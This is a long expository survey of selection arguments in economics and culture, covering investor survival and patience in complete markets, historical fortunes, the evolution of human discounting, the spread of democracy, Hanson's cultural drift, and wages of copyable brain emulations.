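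Alchian's condition for survival was weaker than later summaries suggest. A firm has to make a profit, which requires it only to do better than its actual rivals, even if they all perform poorly. Stephen Enke (1951) argued that under intense competition the survivors would be profit maximisers. In the best-known version of the argument, Milton Friedman (1953) wrote that a business that behaves like a well-informed profit maximiser will prosper and expand, while others lose resources and survive only if outsiders keep supplying more. He concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit.

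Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe two problems with the idea that competition selects for firms that maximise profit. The first comes from Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who modelled a firm that maximises the expected value of the dividends it pays. Such a firm caps its reserves, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that hold more back have some chance of lasting forever, and in the end nearly all the survivors may be firms that did not maximise profit. The second problem is that a firm's profitability depends on prices, which change as its rivals grow. As in rock-paper-scissors, the process need not settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

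### Betting on an event with a 60% chance

The results for investors are more definite. In the standard model, a fixed number of investors live forever and trade claims to a single good. Each has a discount factor, $\beta$, between 0 and 1, so that satisfaction a year from now counts $\beta$ times as much as satisfaction today. Markets are *complete*, meaning investors can bet on or insure against every possible event. The total supply of the good stays within fixed limits. An extra unit is worth less the more a person has, and is extremely valuable to someone who has almost none. Every investor assigns some probability to every event that could happen.

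Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, work through a simple case with two outcomes, A and B, whose chances are the same in every period. Investors have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Each investor consumes a fraction $1-\beta$ of her wealth every period and divides the rest between bets on A and B in proportion to how likely she thinks they are.

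Suppose that A has a 60% chance, and that two investors with the same discount factor put it at 60% and 50%. Whenever A happens, the ratio of the mistaken investor's wealth to the accurate investor's is multiplied by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. Whenever B happens, it is multiplied by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx -0.0201$$

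The mistaken investor therefore loses half his relative wealth about every $\ln 2/0.0201$, or 34, periods.

Luck can hide this for some time. After 34 periods the mistaken investor still has about a one-in-four chance of being ahead, and after 340 periods about 3%. The average of the ratio over all possible histories never falls, since $0.6 \times 0.83 + 0.4 \times 1.25 = 1$. In a few histories B comes up unusually often and the mistaken investor becomes very rich, which balances the many histories in which he is nearly ruined. Average returns are therefore a poor guide to survival. Bradford De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that investors with wrong beliefs can earn higher expected returns by taking more risk, but Blume and Easley point out that such investors may still disappear.

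The price of a claim that pays 1 if A happens is the average of the probabilities the investors assign to A, weighted by their wealth. If the two investors start out equally rich, the price is 0.55. The price becomes more accurate as the accurate investor's share of the wealth grows, even though neither investor learns anything. It reaches about 0.57 when the accurate investor has twice as much as the other, and it approaches 0.60 in the long run.

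Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all investors save the same fraction of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their next-period outcome end up with all of it. If nobody follows that rule, the investor who ends up with the wealth need not be the most accurate forecaster. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let investors choose how much to save and found that, among those with equal discount factors, the accurate forecasters end up with all the wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to any allocation in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, a condition that complete markets guarantee.

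In their result, survival depends only on beliefs and discount factors, not on attitudes to risk. Small disagreements about the probability of an event become extreme over a long enough sequence of events. Someone who puts A at 50% thinks it almost impossible for A to happen 60% of the time over thousands of periods, so he trades away his consumption in that future for more in the futures he expects. An investor who correctly puts A at 60% buys that consumption, and receives it when A happens about 60% of the time.

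### Patience against accuracy

Now suppose that two investors agree about every probability, but one has a yearly discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.96. The first spends 5% of her wealth each year and the second spends 4%. They make the same bets, so luck doesn't affect the ratio of their wealth, which shrinks by a factor of 0.95/0.96 every year. The less patient investor loses half her relative wealth every

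$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(0.96/0.95)} \approx 66 \text{ years}$$

If they start out equal, after 1,000 years she has about one 35,000th as much as the other.

Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a *survival index*:

$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - \sum_s \rho_s \ln\frac{\rho_s}{\rho_{i,s}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is investor $i$'s discount factor, $\rho_s$ is the true probability of outcome $s$, and $\rho_{i,s}$ is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum is zero for someone with correct beliefs and positive for anyone else. An investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. The table assumes one bet a year on the event with a 60% chance.

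| Yearly discount factor | Believed chance | $\ln\beta$ | Loss from error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| 0.96 | 60% | −0.041 | 0 | −0.041 |
| 0.99 | 50% | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.030 |

The third investor ends up with all the wealth despite being wrong, and the price of a claim on A settles at 0.50. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, conclude that prices need not move towards the most accurate beliefs when some investors are more patient than others. Accuracy matters more when people bet more often. If these investors bet monthly instead of yearly, the third investor's error would cost him twelve times as much per year, and his share of the wealth would shrink towards zero.

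### When selection fails to improve prices

Selection can even make prices less accurate. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market which keeps only the most accurate investor loses the benefit of opposite errors cancelling out. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth, and one puts the probability of the 60% event at 50% while the other puts it at 70%. The price starts at 0.60. By the survival index's measure of error, 50% is slightly less wrong than 70%, so the second investor's share of wealth eventually shrinks toward zero and the price moves to 0.50. This could take so long that even after 10,000 periods, the investor who believes 70% has more than a one-in-four chance of being the richer one.

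Real markets are also incomplete. Few people can insure their future wages, for example, or bet on most of the events that will affect them. Blume and Easley explain that in such markets a rational investor may save too little to survive. If optimists bid up the price of shares, the rational investor's best response may be to buy fewer shares and consume more now, while the optimists save more and end up with the wealth.

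Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, found that complete markets don't guarantee selection for accuracy either. It is certain only if total supply is bounded, or if people's relative risk aversion (how strongly they dislike risking a given percentage of their consumption) has a limit. If risk aversion keeps rising as people get richer, they may avoid the extreme bets that would ruin those who are wrong. Kogan and colleagues also showed that an investor can keep affecting prices after her share of consumption has shrunk towards zero. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the valuation of very long-term bonds.

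Even where the hypothesis holds, selection may be too slow to matter. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) describes the process as "excessively slow" when calibrated, and finds that slight differences in preferences can let an irrational investor dominate. Selection slows as errors shrink. An investor who puts the 60% event at 55% has half the error of one who puts it at 50%, but takes four times as long, about 136 periods, to lose half his relative wealth.

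### What happens to actual fortunes

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that investors live forever. Over a 25-year generation, the wealth of an investor with a discount factor of 0.96 grows 30% relative to that of an investor with 0.95. If more than about 23% of patient people's wealth goes to heirs who spend like everyone else, patient people's share of wealth falls even though their wealth grows faster. This calculation ignores the patient heirs of impatient people. High-fertility groups face the same kind of condition.

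A tax at the same rate on all wealth would leave the two investors' relative wealth unchanged, but an extra tax of just over 1% a year on the patient investor would cancel her advantage. Confiscation is a greater danger because it can undo centuries of growth at once. A fund with a 1% chance each year of losing everything has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. Similarly, the anthropologist James Holland Jones points out in Stanford's *Evolutionary theory of economic decisions* that a family's lineage ends if any one generation has no offspring, however well the others did.

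Changing conditions can reverse which beliefs selection favors. If the chance of A suddenly fell from 60% to 40% and neither investor noticed, the one who believes it is 50% would regain in about 11 periods what he had typically lost in 34. An investor who learned from experience could beat both. In Nautilus' *To Become a Better Investor, Think Like Darwin*, the economist Andrew Lo argues that selection makes markets efficient only if the environment stays stable long enough.

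Some old fortunes and firms would exist by luck alone, without any special skill or thrift. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if their heirs continue the game, about a dozen pairs will be left after a thousand years. A long-lived fortune is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many similar fortunes there were to begin with. Merton College, Oxford, has had an endowment since 1264, for example, but a count of similar endowments should include those of the hundreds of English monasteries whose property Henry VIII's government confiscated in the 1530s.

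The economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti used surnames to compare families in Florence in 1427 and 2011. Families with names near the top in 1427 were still wealthier in 2011 than those near the bottom, but only by about a tenth. Over the same period, the more patient investor in the example would have become about 450 times as rich as the other. Nobody knows which Florentines were patient, so the comparison doesn't test patience directly, but it suggests that families rarely keep any such advantage for long.

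Two bequests meant to grow for generations also did worse than planned. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend out at 5% for 200 years, with some spending after the first hundred. He expected each fund to end with about £4 million, or $18 million at the exchange rate of his time. Boston's fund reached about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to accumulate until all his sons and grandsons then living had died. Parliament responded in 1800 with a law restricting such wills. By the time his heirs received the money in the 1850s, legal costs and poor management had consumed most of the growth he intended.

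### Will people who care about the distant future take over?

Robin Hanson is surprised that patient groups have not already won. Competition has favoured organisms, and later nations, religions and firms, that make the future resemble them, so one might expect the winners to plan far ahead. But in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* he notes that financial returns have long been well above growth rates, which suggests that most people and institutions care much less about the distant future than about the present.

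If investments return 5% a year and the world economy grows by 2%, a fund that reinvests everything doubles its share of the economy about every 24 years. It could go from a billionth of the world's wealth to half in about 700 years if returns stayed that high. Returns would probably fall towards the growth rate, because a fund that large would bid up asset prices. Even so, it is puzzling that no fund has come close to owning half the world's wealth.

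Part of the answer may be risk. Safe government bonds have often returned less than the growth rate, so some of the high return on other assets is payment for the chance of heavy losses, and an average return includes lucky histories that most funds will not experience. Hanson offers three other explanations:

- **Genes still control culture.** A child has half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should lead parents to value spending on the next generation about half as much as spending on themselves. Over 25 years that amounts to 2.8% a year, which Hanson considers a fair approximation to actual returns. A reader objected that ageing explains most discounting, because people have little reason to save for a self who will be old.
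- **People are bad at long-term plans.** Projects that cost over \$1 billion usually run late, exceed their budgets and lose money on balance. Anyone who controls a large fund may also steal from it. Groups may therefore have learned to invest in converts, children and war, where it is harder to steal or mismanage the gains.
- **Cultures learn slowly.** They have found ways to pursue a few long-term aims, such as spreading a religion, but no general way to trust people with assets for centuries.

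Hanson leans towards the third explanation. On that view, today's impatience is a temporary disequilibrium, and groups that learn to manage assets for centuries will eventually own most of the world. Franklin's and Thellusson's plans fit both the second and third explanations. If the obstacle is human nature, patient funds may keep failing for as long as humans manage them, but if it is a lack of suitable institutions, a single lasting success could be enough to start moving wealth to patient groups.

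### How evolution shaped human impatience

Selection among investors favours ever greater patience, but selection among organisms does not. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, start from the fact that in a growing population an early birth is worth more than a late one, because the child can begin having descendants sooner. If people live for up to three periods, the population's growth factor $\lambda$ satisfies

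$$1 = \frac{S_0x_1}{\lambda} + \frac{S_0S_1x_2}{\lambda^2} + \frac{S_0S_1S_2x_3}{\lambda^3}$$

where $x_i$ is the expected number of offspring at age $i$ and $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $i$ to the next. Giving up one birth at age $i$ leaves growth unchanged only if it brings $\lambda/S_i$ extra births at the next age. The favoured discount rate is therefore the population growth rate plus the death rate. If a population grows by 1% a year and 2% die, selection favours people who discount the future by about 3% a year.

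Over the 1.8 million years of prehistory that Robson and Robalino consider, average population growth must have been almost zero. That leaves only mortality, perhaps 2% a year, to account for the discount rate, whereas many studies of behaviour imply a rate of about 5%. Robson and Robalino suggest that rare catastrophes explain the difference. Using birth rates among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, they calculate that a population with no deaths before age 45 would grow by 5.5% a year. Ordinary mortality of 2% would reduce growth to 3.5%, and a catastrophe that had a 1% chance of occurring each year and killed 97% of the population would reduce it to zero. Such catastrophes add only about one percentage point to a person's yearly risk of death, but they reduce long-run growth by 3.5 points because population growth compounds. The catastrophes favour neither early nor late births, so the discount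 rate stays at 5.5%.

The arithmetic is consistent, but losing 97% of the population about once a century is hard to believe. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that somewhat less than a million years ago, a disaster reduced the ancestors of modern humans from about 100,000 to 1,000. This shows that enormous losses were possible, but one crash is not evidence that they happened every century. Food shortages could also have kept growth near zero by reducing births, and the predicted rate would then be closer to 2%.

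Natural selection gives no reason to expect people to care equally about all future times. Patient investors who get rich will not change that unless they also have more children or pass on their patience in some other way. But people's discount rates can change. Robson and Robalino argue that selection should favour the ability to adjust patience to the environment, so people in safer conditions may become more patient without any genetic change.

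### What the patient would want

If patient investors did take over, the future would depend on what they were saving for. The survival index contains a discount factor and a set of beliefs, but no term for what an investor values, so a charity and a porcelain collector with the same index would do equally well. In the model, people consume the whole supply each year, so someone who owns nearly all the wealth also consumes nearly all of that supply.

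However, some good aims are urgent. A charity that spends all its money treating malaria this year disappears from the market, while one that keeps its money for the distant future may grow for centuries. The first charity has not failed, because it saved lives. But if selection for patience continued long enough, those focused on helping people alive today would control a shrinking share of wealth.

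There is also no limit to how much patience selection favours. An organisation that spends 1% of its wealth each year loses ground to one that spends 0.1%, and both lose ground to a perfectly patient one that never spends anything. The model excludes perfect patience by requiring every discount factor to be below 1, but a real organisation could treat accumulation as its only purpose and never spend its wealth on anything that anyone values, much as settlers in space might put everything into further expansion.

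## Democracy and modern values

Over the last two centuries, nearly every government has abolished slavery, women have gained the vote almost everywhere that holds elections, and elected leaders have replaced kings and generals in dozens of countries. Two centuries is only about eight human generations, too few for selection to show which values survive in the long run. Forecasting whether these changes will last or go further therefore requires explaining why they happened and judging whether those causes will continue.

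### Values and energy

The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society gets its energy largely determines which values flourish in it. Counting food, fuel and everything else people use, he estimates that foragers capture roughly 5,000 kilocalories per person a day, the most advanced farming societies captured about 30,000, and rich industrial countries capture more than 200,000. The table gives his summary of the typical views in each kind of society.

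| Attitude to | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political inequality | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Inequality of wealth | Bad | Good | Tolerable |
| Inequality between men and women | Tolerable | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Tolerable | Tolerable or bad | Bad |

Morris explains the pattern partly by competition between groups. Foragers own little and can walk away from a bully, so hierarchies rarely last among them. Farming societies needed people to dig canals, build walls and fight for land. Those that accepted kings, forced labour and the authority of husbands could organise more of this work than their egalitarian neighbours. Industrial economies need educated workers who can change jobs and customers with money to spend, so countries that kept serfs, or kept women out of paid work, fell behind.

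Morris's evidence for foragers comes mainly from anthropologists, and for farmers from historians. A comparison by Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues found that wealth inequality is about twice as high in small farming societies as among foragers. In international surveys, people in industrial countries put more weight on equality and personal freedom than people in farming countries do. But three types of society make a very small sample, and industrial countries have copied one another's values, so they aren't independent cases. There are also exceptions, such as Athens, which was a democracy for nearly two centuries in a world of farmers, though only for male citizens. Morris treats it as a special case because trade made it unusually rich.

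The book includes replies from four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford objects to the idea that each age gets the thought it needs. He argues that every age contains rival values, and that the ones that prevail may serve the powerful rather than society as a whole. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values people hold from the values they ought to hold, and suggests that ideology may have distorted farmers' views about hierarchy. The historian Jonathan Spence thinks the book's broad categories miss what life was like for the people in them. The novelist Margaret Atwood asks what would happen to modern values if the energy supply collapsed. Morris replies that nobody could have fooled most of humanity for ten thousand years, so farmers must have accepted hierarchy because it worked for them.

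Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, describe several ways in which a norm can last without doing a society any good. An elite may benefit from the norm and be able to punish anyone who objects. In many former colonies, for example, new rulers kept criminal justice systems that colonial governments had designed to protect themselves from the population. A norm may also survive because the first people to drop it would suffer for doing so. Many men who fought duels thought duelling was senseless, but a man who refused a challenge lost his reputation.

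Morris may still be right that energy sets broad limits on which values can spread. If so, people who extrapolate from the last two centuries are assuming that future economies will reward the same values as industrial ones. Within a few generations, a new source of energy or a new way of getting work done could change which values economies reward.

### Why democracy spread

In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asked whether democracy might be a passing fad. He defined democracy as a system in which elections choose the most important leaders, much of the population can vote, and votes count more or less equally. For most of the 5,000 years since the first states, dictatorship was the normal form of government. A few small Greek states came close to full democracy for a couple of centuries. States with democratic features tended to lose them as they expanded or came under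 the influence of larger states. A sensible observer in the year 1000 would therefore not have predicted today's democracies.

A trend that has lasted 200 years can easily reverse. European witch-hunting took off in the early sixteenth century, killed tens of thousands of people or more, and had almost disappeared by the early eighteenth. Other trends have lasted much longer, including the spread of Christianity and Islam and the rise of states. Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than in 2021. A reader objected that a handful of examples can't show how often two-century trends reverse. Garfinkel agreed that a database of such trends would help.

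His argument also draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their theory, elites resist democracy because it takes power from them, and they give way when they have less to fear from voters or more to fear from revolt. Industrialization reduced the first fear and increased the second. Voters can demand that the government divide up large estates, which landowners can't move abroad, but a car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gain from an educated workforce, so they have less reason to oppose tax-funded schools. Meanwhile, workers in cities can gather in large crowds, strikes do more damage to complicated supply chains, and governments that rely on mass armies need willing soldiers.

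If human labour lost most of its value, for instance because AI could replace it, strikes and refusals to serve would no longer put pressure on anyone. Most people might depend on government payments, which would give them good reason to vote for heavy taxes on the owners of machines. Elites would then have a stronger reason to refuse democracy and could do so at less risk.

Garfinkel doesn't put much trust in any single theory of democratisation, and this one leaves out a lot. India became a democracy when it was poor and mostly rural, while Singapore grew rich under one dominant party. The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf fit better. They are rich, but their governments get much of their revenue from oil rather than from citizens' work, and none of them is a democracy. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was already a democracy when the oil was found.

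A simple model shows why the causes matter more than the length of the trend. Suppose that each year 2% of autocracies become democracies and 1% of democracies break down. Whatever the starting point, the share of countries that are democracies moves towards

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.01} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and closes half the remaining gap about every 23 years. If economic change swapped the two rates, the share would move towards one third just as fast. Two hundred years at the old rates would give democracy no protection against the new ones.

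### The latest figures

The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg, collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. There were 36 democracies fifty years earlier and 95 at the peak in 2016. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies in 2025 could be from 74 to 95.

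The share of people living in democracies has fallen from 50% in 2005 to 26% now, a much larger change than in the number of democratic countries. Only 7% live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also effectively restrain the government. Much of the decline comes from a few very large countries. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India alone has about 1.4 billion people, so the reported fall would be much smaller if experts had rated it slightly higher.

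V-Dem's measure of the level of democracy shows the same difference. The average across countries is back to its 1995 level, while the average weighted by population is back to its 1978 level. The average across countries better reflects how well democracy survives as a form of government, while the weighted average better reflects how people live.

Expert ratings may also reflect the mood of the experts. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline before 2023. Both kinds of evidence could be accurate if governments have weakened courts and newspapers without yet making elections unwinnable. Nord and colleagues, for example, no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy because Congress and the courts restrain the president much less than before,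 but they find that its elections have so far stayed largely the same.

Treisman (2021) argued that the rate of backsliding was not historically unusual, that the economic characteristics of existing democracies explained it well, and that alarm about a worldwide slide into autocracy was exaggerated. He estimated that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States was extremely low. American democracy has since weakened without breaking down. That doesn't refute his estimate, but his general reassurance is less convincing than it was in 2021.

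### Does democracy last because it works better?

Elections let a country remove a bad government without a civil war, and a free press reports mistakes that officials would rather hide. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20% over the following 25 years. If democracies do better, other countries have a reason to copy them, and democracy could spread through something like selection.

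The estimated economic gain from democracy is too small to guarantee that democracy will spread. An extra 20% over 25 years is about 0.7% a year, and it stops compounding once the gain is complete, unlike the 1% advantage of a type that keeps multiplying faster. Countries also rarely conquer one another now, so a richer country doesn't automatically govern more people. A democracy's success spreads its system only if people elsewhere copy it, and the rulers who would have to allow this would lose power. They can also point to China, whose economy has grown faster than almost any democracy's since 1980.

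There is better evidence that wealth protects existing democracies. *Why Democracies Survive* finds that high levels of economic development sustained party competition between 1920 and 2019. Democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down. Party competition itself also helped democracies last to some extent, even in poorer countries.

None of this settles Garfinkel's question. Nearly all the rich countries in that record needed educated workers and taxpayers, so the record can't show whether democracy depends on wealth itself or on the value of people's labour. Even a low risk of breakdown also adds up over long periods. At 1% a year, half of all democracies would break down at least once within about 70 years, and only one in 23,000 would last a thousand years without interruption. Over such a period, the rate at which countries return to democracy matters as much as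 the rate of breakdown.

### Hanson's cultural drift

Since 2023 Robin Hanson has argued that the norms of modern societies may be moving in a harmful direction because selection no longer corrects them. He calls this cultural drift, in the sense that a boat drifts with the current. Unlike genetic drift, it need not be random.

Hanson's argument starts from an analogy with biology. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, describes his view that evolution between species contributes more to adaptation than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. People can easily try a new tool or business method alone, and others can copy it if it works. Hanson thinks this kind of evolution is healthier than ever. But no one can try a new marriage custom or a new idea of what deserves respect without other people's cooperation. If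 everyone in a culture punishes people who deviate from such norms, the norms can improve through selection only when whole cultures succeed or fail.

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares conditions three centuries ago with conditions today:

| | About 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One dominant culture among the world's elites |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures | Cultures hardly ever die |
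| Surroundings | Population doubled in about 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Change from within | Peasants resisted new norms | Activists gain prestige by changing norms |

Some of these figures are imprecise. Hanson says the economy has doubled faster than every 20 years for well over a century, but world output has doubled about every 30 years on average since 1820. The direction of each change is harder to dispute, although the claim that one elite culture dominates the world is a matter of judgement.

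*I Fear Maladaptive Culture* describes the conditions under which culture is likely to become maladaptive. People must have difficulty telling which behaviour leads to success, so that they copy successful people wholesale. Someone who wants to catch more fish can imitate how the best fishers fish, but it is much less clear which of a rich country's customs made it rich. The wider culture must also punish deviation, and there must be too few separate cultures, or they must die out too rarely, for selection between them to work. Even then, little would go wrong if people kept the norms that past selection had produced, so the danger comes when norms keep changing for reasons unrelated to their long-run effects.

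A small calculation shows how these conditions work together. Suppose some norm has a best setting. Each generation, selection closes a fraction $s$ of the gap between the norm and this setting, and then the norm moves at random by a typical distance $\sigma$. In the long run its typical distance from the best setting is

$$D = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-(1-s)^2}}$$

With random movement $\sigma = 1$ and selection strength $s = 0.2$, the norm stays within about 1.7 of the best setting most of the time. If selection weakens to $s = 0.01$ and random movement triples, the typical distance eventually rises to 21. This takes a long time, and after a century, or four generations, the typical distance is only about 6. The numbers are invented, but they show why weaker selection could have few effects on a society for several generations.

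Weak selection is no reason to expect a present trend to continue. It removes a force that might have reversed or sustained the trend, but economic change, fashion and political campaigns still affect it. Someone who thinks liberal values survived because they helped countries succeed should worry when countries no longer fail.

Hanson also expects some drift to be predictable. He thinks farming cultures trained people to work hard, obey, pray and have large families, and that prosperity lets people return to habits more like those of foragers, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity. Morris explains much the same changes differently, arguing that modern values spread because industrial societies need them. Industrial countries that go back to farmers' values should fall behind if Morris is right, but may do better in the long run if Hanson is right, mainly because they will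 have more children.

### How quickly cultures replace one another

Hanson writes that neighbours quickly replaced any peasant culture that went wrong. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) tested this kind of claim in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, using anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea. About 2% to 31% of groups disappeared per 25-year generation, depending on the region. Most of their members survived, scattered and joined other groups. Soltis and colleagues concluded that a single useful custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

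A simple calculation shows why the process is so slow. Suppose that only groups without the custom disappear, and that the surviving groups fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The table gives the time the custom then takes to spread from 1% of groups to 99%.

| Share of groups without the custom that disappear per generation | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11,400 |
| 10% | 2,200 |
| 31% | 620 |

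These times are optimistic, because in reality many groups lose wars for reasons unrelated to any particular custom.

Selection between cultures can also work without conquest. Groups may copy a successful neighbour, or migrants may join it and adopt its customs, and both can be much faster than waiting for groups to disappear. But selection only works if cultures stay different. Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, note that this selection depends on the same kinds of mechanisms that produce tree-like patterns of cultural descent, in which a culture gets most of its customs from its own ancestors. Those patterns blur when people everywhere borrow from everyone else, which supports Hanson's concern about a single world culture.

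The New Guinea figures weaken another part of his case. If 10% of groups without a useful custom disappeared each generation, a custom held by half of all groups would reach only about 60% after a century. Selection this slow could hardly have corrected the changes in norms since 1900, even if the world still had hundreds of thousands of separate cultures. Earlier cultures probably stayed close to workable norms more because their norms changed slowly than because neighbours quickly replaced cultures that failed. If so, faster change would be the main new danger, and the loss of selection would matter mostly over many centuries.

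Falling birth rates are Hanson's main evidence that harmful drift is already happening. A reader of *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* objected that economic changes such as higher wages for women and fewer deaths in childhood explain them better, and that Japan did not reduce its birth rate merely to copy the West. If very different cultures respond in the same way to the same incentives, a shortage of cultures can't be the whole explanation. Groups such as the Amish show that a culture can resist those incentives, but Hanson expects that if they took over the world, they too would become rich and peaceful and begin to drift. He also suggests mental illness, drug addiction and excessive spending on medicine as examples of drift, but these don't test the theory.

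### Can people correct norms by reasoning?

Hanson considers the objection that people might notice a norm is harmful and change it before selection has any effect, but he thinks reason plays a smaller part than it seems to. In his view, humans first learned to copy one another and only later learned to reason well, as one cultural tool among others. They came to rely on reasoning where they could check the results. Basic norms are especially hard to check, so people go on copying them from prestigious members of their culture and find justifications afterwards.

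Buchanan and Powell are more hopeful, though they are answering conservatives in general rather than Hanson. Some conservatives argue that a norm which has lasted for centuries probably does some good that nobody understands. Buchanan and Powell's examples of harmful norms that last undermine this argument. Conservatives also argue that societies resemble a seamless web, so that removing one norm may unravel the rest. Buchanan and Powell answer that selection could never have improved such a society, because every useful change would have damaged something else, so a culture that evolved through selection must have parts that can change fairly independently.

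The end of footbinding in China is an example of reform without selection between cultures. Parents bound their daughters' feet because an unbound girl had poor prospects of marriage, so a family that stopped alone would have harmed its daughter. Reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom had lasted for centuries, but within a few decades it had largely disappeared in much of China, without a rival culture having to replace Chinese culture.

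Buchanan and Powell accept that reformers may overlook bad side effects, and recommend contained experiments. One region can allow same-sex marriage, or permit a drug for medical use only, while others watch the results. They note that many predicted disasters never came, including those that critics of in vitro fertilisation expected in the 1970s. This method works best when effects show up within a few years and stay within the region that tried the change. It helps much less with a norm that lowers birth rates slowly over three generations, or one that people everywhere adopt at once. Experiments need separate places to compare, so the shortage of cultures that Hanson describes also makes it harder to reason about norms.

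Even a perfect experiment would not settle what counts as harm. Buchanan and Powell judge norms by people's freedom and welfare, whereas Hanson judges them by whether the people who hold them, or their successors, will still exist. He argues that anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to survive. But values can also last by winning converts. Deaths outnumbered births in many medieval cities, yet city life continued for centuries because people kept arriving from the countryside and adopting city customs. Societies with low birth rates could last in the same way if other groups keep having more children than they need to maintain their numbers and enough of those children leave.

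## Human minds that could be copied

Human reproduction is slow. Pregnancy takes nine months, a child needs nearly two decades to become a productive worker, and many couples who could afford another child don't want one. These limits would not apply to a brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain that is accurate enough to think and act as that person did. As Bostrom describes it, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, and reconstruct a map of its neurons and the strengths of their connections, which a computer could then run. Nobody can do this today, but if it became possible, copying a trained adult would be much like copying a file.

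### Copying until the wage covers only the hardware

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start life without the original's possessions, spouse or job. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Since the copy could practise law at once, that depends mainly on what contract lawyers earn. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the money for its own computer and repay the loan from its wages.

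As long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest wage an emulated lawyer will accept, more copies of her are worth making, and each one lowers the wage a little. Copying stops when the wage reaches her minimum. Even if most emulations refused to take part, a few willing ones could supply all the lawyers the market could use. If there were enough volunteers that they couldn't agree to keep wages high, pay would fall to the lowest wage any capable volunteer accepted, and a large share of all contract lawyers would be copies of that one person.

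The lowest wage that an emulation can live on is the cost of running its computer. Hanson gave Gizmodo a slightly fuller formula. With everything measured over a whole career, the wage is

$$w = c + \frac{T}{n} + e$$

where $c$ is the cost of renting and running the hardware, $T$ is the cost of training one emulation for the job, $n$ is the number of copies made after training, and $e$ is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Suppose that a career lasts 40 years and that training costs as much as 20 years of hardware. A worker who trained alone must earn 50% more than the hardware costs. If 1,000 copies share the training, each needs only 0.05% more.

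Talent would also no longer be expensive, because employers could copy the best worker as easily as any other. In a passage from his later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), reprinted by Econlib, Hanson expects employers to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost more. He allows for wages somewhat above the minimum, estimating that once 1,000 people have become emulations and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, nearly all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities.

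### A thousandfold income gone in 13 weeks

Suppose that average income is 1,000 times what it costs to run one emulation, that copies double every week, and that total output doubles every month. Each week output completes only 0.23 of a doubling, so income per copy loses the other 0.77. It reaches the cost of running an emulation after

$$t = \frac{\log_2 1000}{1 - 7/30.4} \approx 13 \text{ weeks}$$

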